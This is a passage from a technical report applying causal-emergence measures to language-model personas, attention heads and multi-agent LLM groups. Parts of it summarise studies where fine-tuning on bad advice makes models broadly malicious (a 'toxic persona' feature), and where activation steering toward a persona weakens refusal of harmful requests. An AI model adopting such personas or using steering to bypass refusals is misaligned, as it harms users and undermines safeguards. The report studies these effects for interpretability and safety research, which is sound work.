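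Training the synergistic half of the heads led to the highest accuracy on MATH. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. The advantage was about 1.4 over training random heads and about 5.0 over training redundant heads. A $g$ of 5.0 is very large by the usual standards, but it partly reflects how similar the repeated runs were. If the spread within each condition were half a percentage point, a $g$ of 5.0 would be a gap of 2.5 points.

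Each run's score was its best result from six evaluations on MATH. This raises the scores in all three conditions, especially those whose results fluctuate most. The location of the heads is a possible explanation here too.

The advantage disappeared under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this training encourages memorisation, and that a model can store memorised facts anywhere. That is plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

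#### Parts without a macro variable

The study compares pairs of heads with the individual heads. A theorem by Rosas and colleagues implies that if two heads have synergy, some feature of the pair is emergent by their definition. But the study doesn't propose a feature, so there is no macro variable to score. It also covers only pairs, so it could not detect synergy that requires three or more heads. It leaves out the other large component of each layer, the multilayer perceptrons, which researchers think store facts.

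Riedl and Rosas connect these results with work on other networks, whose synergy increased as they learned more varied tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Clauw and colleagues as partial support for their prediction about grokking, because it found a shift between redundancy and synergy.

### Groups of language-model agents

In Riedl (2025), *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, each part is an entire language model and the macro level is a group of ten. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the group's size or each other's guesses. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

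Agents that all follow the same strategy do badly. If ten agents always guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach 253 and swing between too high and too low. The group needs some agents to guess higher than others.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the agents received only the instructions for the game.
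- **Persona:** each agent also received a character description, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computing and loves classical music.
- **Persona and others:** each agent received a character description and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

Riedl calls the last of these the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds. A "persona" here is text in an agent's prompt. It is part of the experimental treatment, not a macro variable that Riedl scores.

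#### The tests

The microstate is the list of ten guesses, each adjusted by subtracting a tenth of the target. The macro variable is the group error, the total of the guesses minus the target. It is exactly the sum of the ten adjusted guesses, so it supervenes on them. Riedl used three tests, all of which look one round ahead:

- Ψ, with the group error as the feature and the ten agents as the parts.
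- The synergy between two agents' present guesses about their joint next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
- The information that three agents together carry about the next group error, and how much of it the best pair among them would miss.

He sorted each variable into two bins because games are short, and more bins would have left too few rounds in each. To judge the scores, he compared them with scores from data shuffled in ways that destroyed coordination between agents.

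This study compares two levels, the group and the agent, by using Ψ to measure a feature of the group against its members. It does not use the activations inside the ten models.

#### The results

Ψ was slightly higher on average than in the shuffled data. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%, so the evidence for emergence comes from pooling hundreds of groups.

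The other tests' results depended on the condition and on the details of the analysis. Each $p$-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ above shuffled data ($p$) | $1.5\times10^{-16}$ | $6.6\times10^{-7}$ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
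| Information from three agents above shuffled data ($p$) | 0.97 | 0.85 | $3.5\times10^{-14}$ |
| Pair synergy with three bins, time trends removed ($p$) | 0.0004 | $3.2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.99 |
| Pair synergy with three bins, compared with simulated simple agents ($p$) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The last two rows show opposite results for the same games and the same measure. When Riedl removed steady trends from each agent's guesses, the first two conditions showed synergy and the third did not. When he instead removed what a group of simple agents following a fixed halving strategy would have done, only the third condition showed it. Riedl regards the comparison with simple agents as stricter because it excludes patterns that need no coordination. His preference is reasonable, but the finding still depends on the choice of baseline.

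The third row shows the clearest effect of the instruction to think about others. In those groups, the guesses of three agents carried information about the next group error, while in the other two conditions they carried practically none. But the best pair of agents carried nearly all of that information. Riedl concludes that the agents had converged on a stable shared pattern, which is robust but partly redundant. This would also explain why these groups had the least pair synergy.

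A separate statistical test checked whether agents consistently behaved differently from one another. They did so more often with personas, and even more often with the added instruction. Some agents mentioned their assigned background when explaining a guess. One cited its experience of corralling cattle before choosing a number near the middle.

The experiment had no condition with the instruction but without personas, so it shows what the instruction adds to personas but not whether the instruction would have worked alone.

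#### What the groups gained

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often GPT-4.1 groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with a lot of both did better ($p=0.014$). Riedl takes this to mean that group members need to agree on the goal and contribute to it in different ways. His estimate of how much the added instruction improved success by increasing synergy was small, and its confidence interval included zero ($p=0.053$).

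He repeated the experiments with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 had success rates and signs of emergence similar to GPT-4.1's, and did better with personas than without. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about how to reconcile its own strategy with the group's feedback.

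The group inevitably has some influence on its members in this game, because each agent learns after every round whether the group error was positive or negative. The experimenter has therefore provided a channel from the macro variable to the parts. In most systems where people look for emergence, including a single language model, researchers also have to find out whether such a channel exists.

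### Agents that learn by trial and error

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) asked whether emergence increases as an artificial agent learns. They trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning in six simulated environments, ranging in difficulty from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They varied the training algorithm and the network's design, and recorded the activity of a 64-unit layer as each agent acted.

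ΦID is impractical for 64 parts, so for each recording the units were split into two groups and the activity in each group was averaged. The two averages are the parts, and the pair is the whole. The emergence score is the pair's emergence capacity.

In five environments, emergence and reward tended to change in the same direction over the long term, with agreement between 0.35 and 1.00 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the Minecraft-like game, they tended to change in opposite directions, with a score of −0.95. Step by step, agreement was close to zero in every environment. More ordinary measures of the same units, such as their entropy and how much their activity varied together over time, agreed with reward about as well as emergence did.

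Pigozzi and Levin also used measurements from the first fifth of training to predict each agent's final reward. Emergence predicted it better than the best single ordinary measure in all six environments. But the ordinary measures combined predicted it better than emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to the combined measures improved the predictions in three environments and made no difference in the other three.

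The score seems to contain some useful information about learning, but most of it is also available from simpler measures. Pigozzi and Levin acknowledge that they have not shown that emergence causes learning. They did not choose a macro variable, so the study does not show whether a coarse description of an agent works better than a description of its 64 units.

### Tokens and synthetic data

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, use "macro" and "micro" differently, to mean a sequence of tokens and individual tokens. Their measure, information emergence, compares how much the sequence reduces uncertainty with how much the individual tokens do. They calculate it at each layer of a transformer to measure how well the model extracts meaning from text.

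In this report's terms, the sequence is the microstate and the individual tokens are its parts. The "macro" level is therefore the more detailed level, and a sequence can reduce uncertainty more than a single token simply because it contains more. The measure is closer to Rosas and colleagues' comparisons of a whole with its parts than to Hoel's comparisons of fine and coarse descriptions.

*Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions* describes an experiment in which researchers built a macro level into a transformer's training data. They generated the training sequences with a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states can be observed only through the outputs they produce. A parameter controlled how much macro structure the hidden Markov model had. After training the transformer, they examined its residual stream, the set of activations that each layer reads and adds to.

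The transformer's internal representations changed systematically as the experimenters varied the parameter. They describe this as preliminary evidence that networks form abstractions when their training data come from a process with macro structure. Because the experimenters know the correct macro description in advance, which no one does for human text, they can check whether the network has found it.

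However, these levels belong to the process that generated the data. A network may represent that process's macrostates even if no coarse description of its own activations scores higher than the detailed one. For example, a network could encode "low" and "high" in the earlier eight-state system and still use many finer distinctions between activations to choose its next output.

### Networks that learn a macro variable

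In most of these studies, researchers either chose the macro variable or did without one. McSharry and colleagues, whose method for finding emergent features appeared earlier, used a network to find one. Riedl and Rosas explain that Ψ can serve as a training objective. A network takes the state of the parts as input and outputs a candidate feature, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the feature's Ψ. This works because Ψ changes gradually as the weights change.

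This avoids having to guess which feature might be emergent, and it could in principle apply to activations. However, training can exploit any weakness in Ψ. For example, a network could get a high score by adding up smooth signals that have no effect on one another. Because Ψ penalises redundancy, training will also steer the network away from features that many parts carry information about, even when those features are useful for prediction.

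A network trained to maximise EI must also meet the accuracy requirement mentioned earlier, because merging states that behave differently can raise the score. The shuffled data in Riedl's tests serve the same purpose, which is to rule out high scores that would not mean much. A learned feature also needs to be checked on data that the network did not see in training.

### The missing comparison

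None of the studies described here uses EI, the causal primitives, Ψ or a test of closure to compare a persona-level or other behavioural description of a language model with its activations. Riedl assigned personas and measured their effects on groups, but he had no access to GPT-4.1's activations and did not score a persona as a variable. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded activity inside language models, but only as the strength of each head's output, which could be the same for two different personas.

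## Turning a persona into a variable that can be measured

To score a language model's persona, such as a pirate, we have to choose four things that came with the toy systems in earlier sections: a list of states, a time step, a way to set each state, and a detailed description to use as a baseline. Researchers who study personas for other reasons, mostly to keep models from behaving badly, have already tried several options for each.

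### Characters or trait scores

A persona-level variable can take discrete values, such as "pirate" and "tutor", or vary by degree, like a score for how sycophantic (eager to flatter) a reply is. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built both kinds from the same data. They listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) for each. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 240 questions under every prompt. A separate language model judged whether each answer adopted the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role with enough successful answers, Lu and colleagues computed a "role vector" by averaging the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of those answers.

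Depending on the model, only 4 to 19 directions account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors. The strongest direction runs from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultants and reviewers, and the model's default character, the Assistant, lies close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average of the role vectors. The score of any activation is its position along this axis.

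Dividing the axis into intervals assigns each activation to exactly one macrostate according to its score, as a coarse-graining requires. A list of characters needs extra rules to do this, because a model may play a pirate who is also a tutor, or a character not on the list.

However, characters that behave differently can get similar scores. Lu and colleagues gave models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A straight axis may also be the wrong shape. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which extracted activations for about 2,000 persona descriptions and 40 questions, treats personas as points on a curved surface. If that is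 right, equal intervals on a straight axis could cover very different amounts of change in character.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measures a persona by the share of a model's replies that a judge classifies as, for example, "unsafe". A rate of 30% describes a collection of replies, not the model's state at any one moment, so an investigator would have to use the label of each reply to fill in a transition matrix.

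### Three ways to set a persona

A system prompt sets a persona by changing the tokens. Activation steering leaves the tokens alone and adds a vector $v$ to a layer's activations $h$ while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, changes the model's weights.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common recipe for $v$, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name persona vectors. It starts from a written description of a trait and computes $v$ as the average of activations with the trait minus the average of activations without it. Adding $v$ strengthens the trait, subtracting it weakens the trait, and an activation's position along $v$ serves as a trait score.

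Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis. Without steering, Qwen still called itself a language model when a prompt told it to act as a debugger. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, so the intervention changed much more than the intended role.

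They also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the score. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a harmful persona, without lowering performance on four tests of other abilities. Lu and colleagues picked the layers and threshold using these same tests, so results on new tests may be worse. Capping only sets a minimum score, whereas the causal emergence measures require setting the system to a particular state.

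Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a persona variable by studying a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice in one field. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, a model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. To find what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled the bad behaviour.

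The strongest feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them rarer. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Steering with the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors.

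Fine-tuning can also reverse the change. When a model had become malicious after learning to write insecure code, 35 small training steps on secure code reduced the share of malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The two retrained models had similar malice scores, but the one trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often.

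Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far such changes spread. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and counted unsafe answers in others, such as home repairs. If $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the two rates, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The slope $b$ shows how strongly the persona spreads. One line per pair of fields fitted all five models well under full-model training, for both unsafe advice and sycophancy. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the median $R^2$ (1 for perfect prediction) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice.

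Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for setting a state. The weights determine how one state leads to the next, so changing them gives the model a new transition matrix instead of moving it to a different row of the old one.

The choice of states also limits the choice between prompting and steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared average scores for how well each method produced a target behaviour:

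| Target | Steering | Prompting Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering works about as well as prompting for traits that vary by degree, but much worse for complete characters. A direction can also indicate a trait well but be less effective at changing it, as in work on five broad personality traits cited by *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026).

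### One label, several effects

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models the same 25 personality profiles by prompting and by steering, and sent them harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted and the most dangerous when steered. To check whether steering simply produced a stronger version of the persona, Li and colleagues matched the two methods on how strongly the persona showed in harmless conversation. After matching, the prompted persona gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of harmful requests, and the steered one to 81.8%.

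Their explanation is that the direction for conscientiousness in this model points away from the direction associated with refusing requests. Steering towards conscientiousness therefore weakens refusal, regardless of what the word means to a human reader. The reversal did not appear in Gemma 3 27B, where the choice of persona made little difference and every steered persona gave unsafe answers to 9.5–11.7% of requests.

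The activations differed too. Li and colleagues compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.83 to 0.92 for two kinds of prompt, but only 0.11 to 0.20 for steering.

This is the problem of ambiguous manipulation that Eberhardt and Lee described. Averaging the prompted and steered versions of the agreeable persona equally would give an unsafe rate of 42.8%, which matches neither version. Hoel's rule would give equal weight to every microstate with the label. If microstates are token sequences, that includes a vast number of texts that nobody would write. If they are activations, which can take any value in a continuous range, equal weighting is undefined until someone sets the limits of that range. In practice, researchers choose a handful of prompts, such as the five per role that Lu and colleagues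 used, and the score would depend on that choice.

Fine-tuning has the same ambiguity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers near the input on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained three layers near the output. Two models could therefore be equally unsafe on medical questions but not on others. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy.

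A persona trait's measured value can depend on how the trait's vector was extracted. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted vectors for five traits, such as formality, from two small models. One method took the difference between average activations, and the other took the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either had nearly the same measured effect on the trait. Grouping activations by their position along one vector would therefore produce very different macrostates from grouping them along the other.

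Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue mathematically that different steering vectors can have the same effect. Near a given activation, adding a small multiple $\alpha v$ of a steering vector $v$ changes the model's output by about $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activation. If $Jv_0=0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. The argument is sound for a single prompt, but $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that does nothing in one context may do something in another. The experiment also has a weakness, since two vectors that both had little effect would look equivalent.

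### Tokens, turns and conversations

The time step could be one token, one turn (a user's message and the model's reply) or a whole conversation. A persona rarely changes from one token to the next, so at that scale its current state would mostly predict no change. If the step is a whole conversation, there is no next state unless the model carries something over to another conversation. Most evidence about the stability of personas concerns turns.

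Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

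A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the Assistant Axis well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but barely predicted the change since the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on the previous position. That is plausible, but they did not use the previous position as a predictor, and because users tend to stay on one subject, the latest message also carries information about earlier turns. Either way, a transition matrix between personas has to include some assumption about what users say.

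How much a persona appears to change also depends on how it is measured. *SPASM* (2026) repeats probe questions, such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and measures how far the answers move from the first ones. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' self-reports with an observer's ratings. Between turns 6 and 18, the average rating of Claude's default persona rose by about half a standard deviation in the self-reports and by a little more than one in the observer's ratings.

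A direction in the activations can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model claimed to be conscious. For questions about consciousness, the direction reversed, so answers the researchers counted as false now appeared on the "true" side. General science questions were largely unaffected. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the direction flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing.

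In separate tests, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They studied directions for truth and ethics, not personas, but the result matters for any macrostate defined by a fixed direction. If the "honest" state corresponds to different behaviour at turn 1 and turn 10, one transition matrix can't describe both turns.

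### What to compare the persona with

The token context is the most complete baseline, because with fixed weights it determines every activation. But contexts grow with each token and almost never repeat, so observing them doesn't provide enough data to estimate a transition matrix. Some steered activations also can't be produced by any text, so experiments that set personas by steering need a baseline made of activations.

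Many studies read a persona from one layer. *PersonaManifold*, for example, uses the activations at the last token of a reply. These activations are a convenient but incomplete baseline, because attention heads also bring in information from earlier tokens. Lu and colleagues' score averages over all the tokens in a reply, so it isn't a function of the last token's activations and could predict the next turn better simply because the baseline leaves out the rest of the reply. For a fair comparison, the microstate has to include the activations at every token of the turn.

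*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* offers the further option of grouping the present states but leaving the next states in full detail. An investigator could then ask how much a persona determines about the model's next activations, not only about its next persona. Much of the detail in those activations may have little to do with character, since the directions Lu and colleagues found accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations in ordinary chats.

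### Which axes count as parts

Rosas and colleagues' measures also require the investigator to divide the baseline into parts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the individual numbers in a layer's activations need not be natural parts. Every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through a matrix. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting all those matrices to match changes every number in the stream, but the model computes the same function. Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model with 200 million weights, and its error hardly changed. *ARO* (2026) notes that the equivalence is exact for transformers that use RMSNorm, a common way of rescaling activations.

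Ψ, the information a feature carries about its own future minus the total that single parts carry about it, depends on the choice of axes. Suppose that a persona is one direction in a stream of 1,280 numbers, and that its score at one step has a correlation of 0.9 with its score at the next. If the scores are Gaussian, the persona carries 1.2 bits about its own future. Suppose also that the persona's direction makes the same angle with every axis, and that the other directions are independent noise of equal size. The 1,280 numbers, taken one at a time, then carry about 0.6 bits in total about the persona's future, so Ψ is about 0.6 bits. Rotating the axes so that one of them lies along the persona's direction doesn't change the model's text, but the number on that axis then carries all 1.2 bits by itself, and Ψ is zero.

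Even Hoel's scores, which depend only on the states, can change when the axes are rotated. Activations are continuous, and if the investigator defines states by dividing each axis into bins, rotating the axes changes the states.

Trained models do have unusual axes. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation, the values were distributed as they would be if no axis were special. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this, since a small model trained with a simpler method showed no special axes. But models that Elhage and colleagues trained with rotations built in performed just as well. The axes may therefore stand out because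 of how training works, without being a better way than others to divide the model into parts.

The axes can also differ between training runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on experiments on small transformers, that models trained from different random starting points compute the same function with differently rotated streams. Position 7 in one model would then not correspond to position 7 in another, and Ψ could differ between two models that behave alike.

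Attention heads and single neurons are safer choices. The same work finds that researchers can reorder heads and neurons, or rescale neurons, without changing the function, and neither change affects mutual information. The numbers inside a head still depend on an arbitrary rotation of its axes, but the length of its output vector does not. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded that length, so the choice of axes doesn't affect their scores. However, most of the persona variables described here are directions rather than lengths.

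## What each measure would say about the persona level

None of the studies described so far scored a persona against a language model's tokens or activations, so the calculations below are original. They apply the published formulas to invented examples, except where the text names an experiment.

### Effective information depends on how many prompts each persona has

A persona-level variable with $K$ states can have an EI of at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 4 bits for 16 personas. It reaches that maximum only if the current persona fully determines the next one and no two personas lead to the same one, as when a model always stays in the character it starts in.

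Suppose a model has eight microstates and two personas, a pirate and a tutor. At each step it keeps its persona with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Given the current persona, the next one has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the persona level has an EI of $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. The EI of the eight microstates depends on how they divide between the personas and on how much detail carries over from one step to the next.

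| Microstates per persona | What happens within a persona | EI, eight microstates | EI, two personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | The next microstate is random | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 7 and 1 | The next microstate is random | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 4 and 4 | Each microstate has its own successor, and the persona never changes | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | Each microstate has its own successor in each persona | 2.53 | 0.53 |

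In the second row, the tutor has seven of the eight microstates. If the experimenter sets all eight equally often, the tutor comes next 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next persona. Knowing the present microstate reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the EI is 0.25 bits.

If every persona has the same number of microstates, choosing evenly among personas is the same as choosing evenly among microstates. Both levels then have the same intervention distribution, so by the data-processing inequality the persona level can at best tie, as in the first row. If the microstates are the five system prompts that Lu and colleagues wrote for each role, no experiment on them could show a gain in EI.

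A researcher who writes 70 tutor prompts and 10 pirate prompts gets the same scores as the unbalanced set in the second row, 0.25 and 0.53, if all the prompts for a persona have the same effects. Deleting 60 of the tutor prompts removes the gain without changing the model. In a real model, far more contexts probably lead to the default assistant than to a pirate, but the ratio depends on which texts the researcher counts.

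Real models resemble the last two rows more closely, because the conversation so far stays in the context. Two prompts that differ in one word still differ after the model has written its next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits, so a context of 100 tokens can carry about 1,700. Nearly all of that remains after the next step, whereas the choice among 16 personas can carry at most 4 bits.

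### Why a window of text leaves almost no room for a gain in CP

Hoel's second theory divides EI by its maximum to get CP, so the persona level no longer scores lower just because it has fewer states. In the first row of the table, CP rises from 0.18 for the eight microstates to 0.53 for the two personas, even though EI is the same for both. In the last row, CP falls from 0.84 to 0.53.

To calculate CP for a real context, we need a fixed list of states, but a context grows with every token. One solution is to keep only the latest $T$ tokens. At each step this window drops its oldest token and adds a new one, so consecutive windows share $T-1$ tokens.

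Let $v$ be the size of the vocabulary. There are $v^T$ possible windows, so the maximum EI is $T\log_2 v$. Anyone who sees the next window knows the $T-1$ shared tokens exactly. If the experimenter sets all windows equally often, those tokens carry $(T-1)\log_2 v$ bits about the present window. The new token may add something about the dropped one, but it can't take any of this information away. Therefore

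$$CP_{\text{micro}}\;\ge\;\frac{(T-1)\log_2 v}{T\log_2 v}=1-\frac1T.$$

CP can't exceed 1, so no grouping of the windows can gain more than $1/T$. The persona must also change very rarely for there to be any gain. The last column gives this condition for two personas that switch equally often in both directions.

| Window length | Largest possible gain in CP | The persona must last, on average, more than |
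|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 1,200 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 15,000 tokens |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 190,000 tokens |

A longer time step raises the limit. If each step adds $m$ tokens, consecutive windows share $T-m$ tokens, and the limit becomes $m/T$. With 500-token turns and an 8,000-token window, a persona could gain up to about 0.06.

Almost all of the $v^T$ windows are random strings of tokens that nobody would write, but using only realistic text makes the limit tighter. Suppose that a researcher uses 80 prompts, five for each of 16 personas, and that no two are identical after the first token. The next window then identifies the prompt with certainty. The 80 prompts have an EI of $\log_2 80\approx 6.3$ bits, the maximum for 80 states, so CP is 1 and no grouping can raise it.

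Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence disappears when the micro level has no uncertainty and no two causes share an effect, but says most causal models in science are far from this condition. Over a long window of text, a language model comes close to this condition because it keeps a nearly complete record of what came before.

### Sufficiency and necessity give a different answer

For a window of text, the version of CP built from sufficiency and necessity can disagree widely with the entropy version used so far.

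Only a tiny fraction of all windows can precede a given window, because they must end with its first $T-1$ tokens, so average necessity is almost exactly 1. Sufficiency is the probability of the exact next window, which equals the probability of the new token. If the model gives its three most likely tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every step, average sufficiency is $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$, and the score is also about 0.54, however long the window is.

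Suppose each of two personas persists from one token to the next with probability 0.999. Average sufficiency and average necessity are both about 0.998, so the score is 0.996. The persona level scores 0.46 higher than the token level, whereas the gain under the entropy version is at most $1/T$.

The entropy version measures the uncertainty about the new token as a share of everything the window could contain, and this share shrinks as the window grows. But sufficiency concerns the exact next window, which changes if even one token is different.

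The result also depends on whether the model samples its tokens or always chooses the most likely one. In the second case, sufficiency is 1 at the token level and the gain disappears, even if the persona lasts just as long. Any feature of a conversation that changes slowly would score as well as the persona does. A conversation in French usually stays in French, so "French" and "English" would also score near 1.

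### What a single layer leaves out

If the baseline is one layer's activations at the latest token, the researcher first has to deal with continuous values, because Hoel's original EI applies only to discrete states. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* extends EI to continuous linear systems, but a language model isn't linear, so the researcher would probably sort activations into bins.

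If a layer holds 4,096 numbers for each token and the researcher sorts each number into two bins, the largest possible EI is 4,096 bits. To find the actual EI, the researcher overwrites the layer's activations at the latest token and looks at the same layer one token later. In a transformer, the new activations come from the layers below, which the researcher has not changed, and from the new token. The change can therefore affect the next microstate only by altering which token the model picks. One token carries at most 17 bits, so CP is at most $17/4096\approx 0.004$, and the largest possible gain rises from $1/T$ to more than 0.99.

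However, the same restriction applies to the persona if the researcher reads it from the same layer. Making that layer more pirate-like at one token affects the next reading only through a single word, perhaps "Arr", so the persona may also score close to zero.

Filling in the transition matrix by watching the model run would give a very different result. The persona reading at one token almost always agrees with the reading at the next, so its CP would be close to 1. Much of that agreement would come from the earlier text, which influences both readings, so one reading could predict the next without causing it.

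Including the activations at all $T$ tokens brings back the original limit. A token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same once the model has calculated them. At each step the list loses one token's activations and gains another's, as the window of text does.

### A persona spread over many units has a negative Ψ

The Ψ of a persona, the score by Rosas and colleagues, depends heavily on how many parts carry the persona.

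Suppose again that two personas each last from one step to the next with probability 0.9, so that the persona carries 0.53 bits about its own future. Suppose also that 100 units each match the persona 80% of the time and make independent errors. A majority vote among them recovers the persona almost perfectly. Each unit carries 0.17 bits about the next persona, so

$$\Psi\approx 0.53-100\times 0.173\approx -16.8.$$

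The units don't have to be good indicators of the persona. With 1,000 units that each match it only 55% of the time, a majority vote is still right 99.9% of the time. Each unit carries less than 0.005 bits about the next persona, but together they lower Ψ to about −4.1.

A stable persona may be especially likely to get a negative score. Riedl and Rosas explain that redundancy makes a system robust because several parts carry the same information, whereas losing one part can destroy synergy. If a persona survives when researchers switch off some of the model's attention heads, many heads probably carry it. A large negative score could then occur whether or not the persona is emergent, as with the copied bit in the discussion of Ψ.

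The correction by Sas and colleagues changes the sign. With the minimum mutual information rule, the first correction adds back $99\times 0.173$ bits in the example with 100 units, which gives

$$\Psi^{(1,1)}\approx 0.53-0.17=0.36 \text{ bits}.$$

For the 1,000 weaker units, the corrected score is higher still, about 0.53 bits. A positive score here means that many noisy readings together are better than one, which is true of 1,000 noisy thermometers as well as of a persona.

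Further corrections require a lot of computation. Sas and colleagues show that the number of redundancy terms grows quickly with each order of correction. For 1,000 units, the second correction needs about 1,000 terms and the third about 500,000.

A positive uncorrected Ψ would be more interesting if the parts were the lengths of the attention heads' outputs, which don't depend on the choice of axes. Even then, it should exceed the scores computed after shuffling the heads' activity over time.

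### Does the context help to predict the next persona?

Closure is the easiest of the four ideas to apply to a persona. A persona is closed if its history predicts its future as accurately as the activations or the context do. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) requires this to hold for any number of steps ahead.

All four systems in the first table are closed. Their microstates differ in many ways, but every microstate of a persona has the same probability of keeping it. EI is higher at the persona level in one of these systems, higher at the microstate level in two, and equal at both levels in the other, so closure and EI measure different things.

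Closure fails if some contexts are more likely than others to keep their persona. Suppose that, for both the pirate and the tutor, half the contexts keep the persona with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.81, and that each step assigns the context to one of the halves at random. The average is still 0.9, so the persona carries 0.53 bits about the next persona. The exact context carries 0.61 bits, so the persona label leaves out 0.08 bits.

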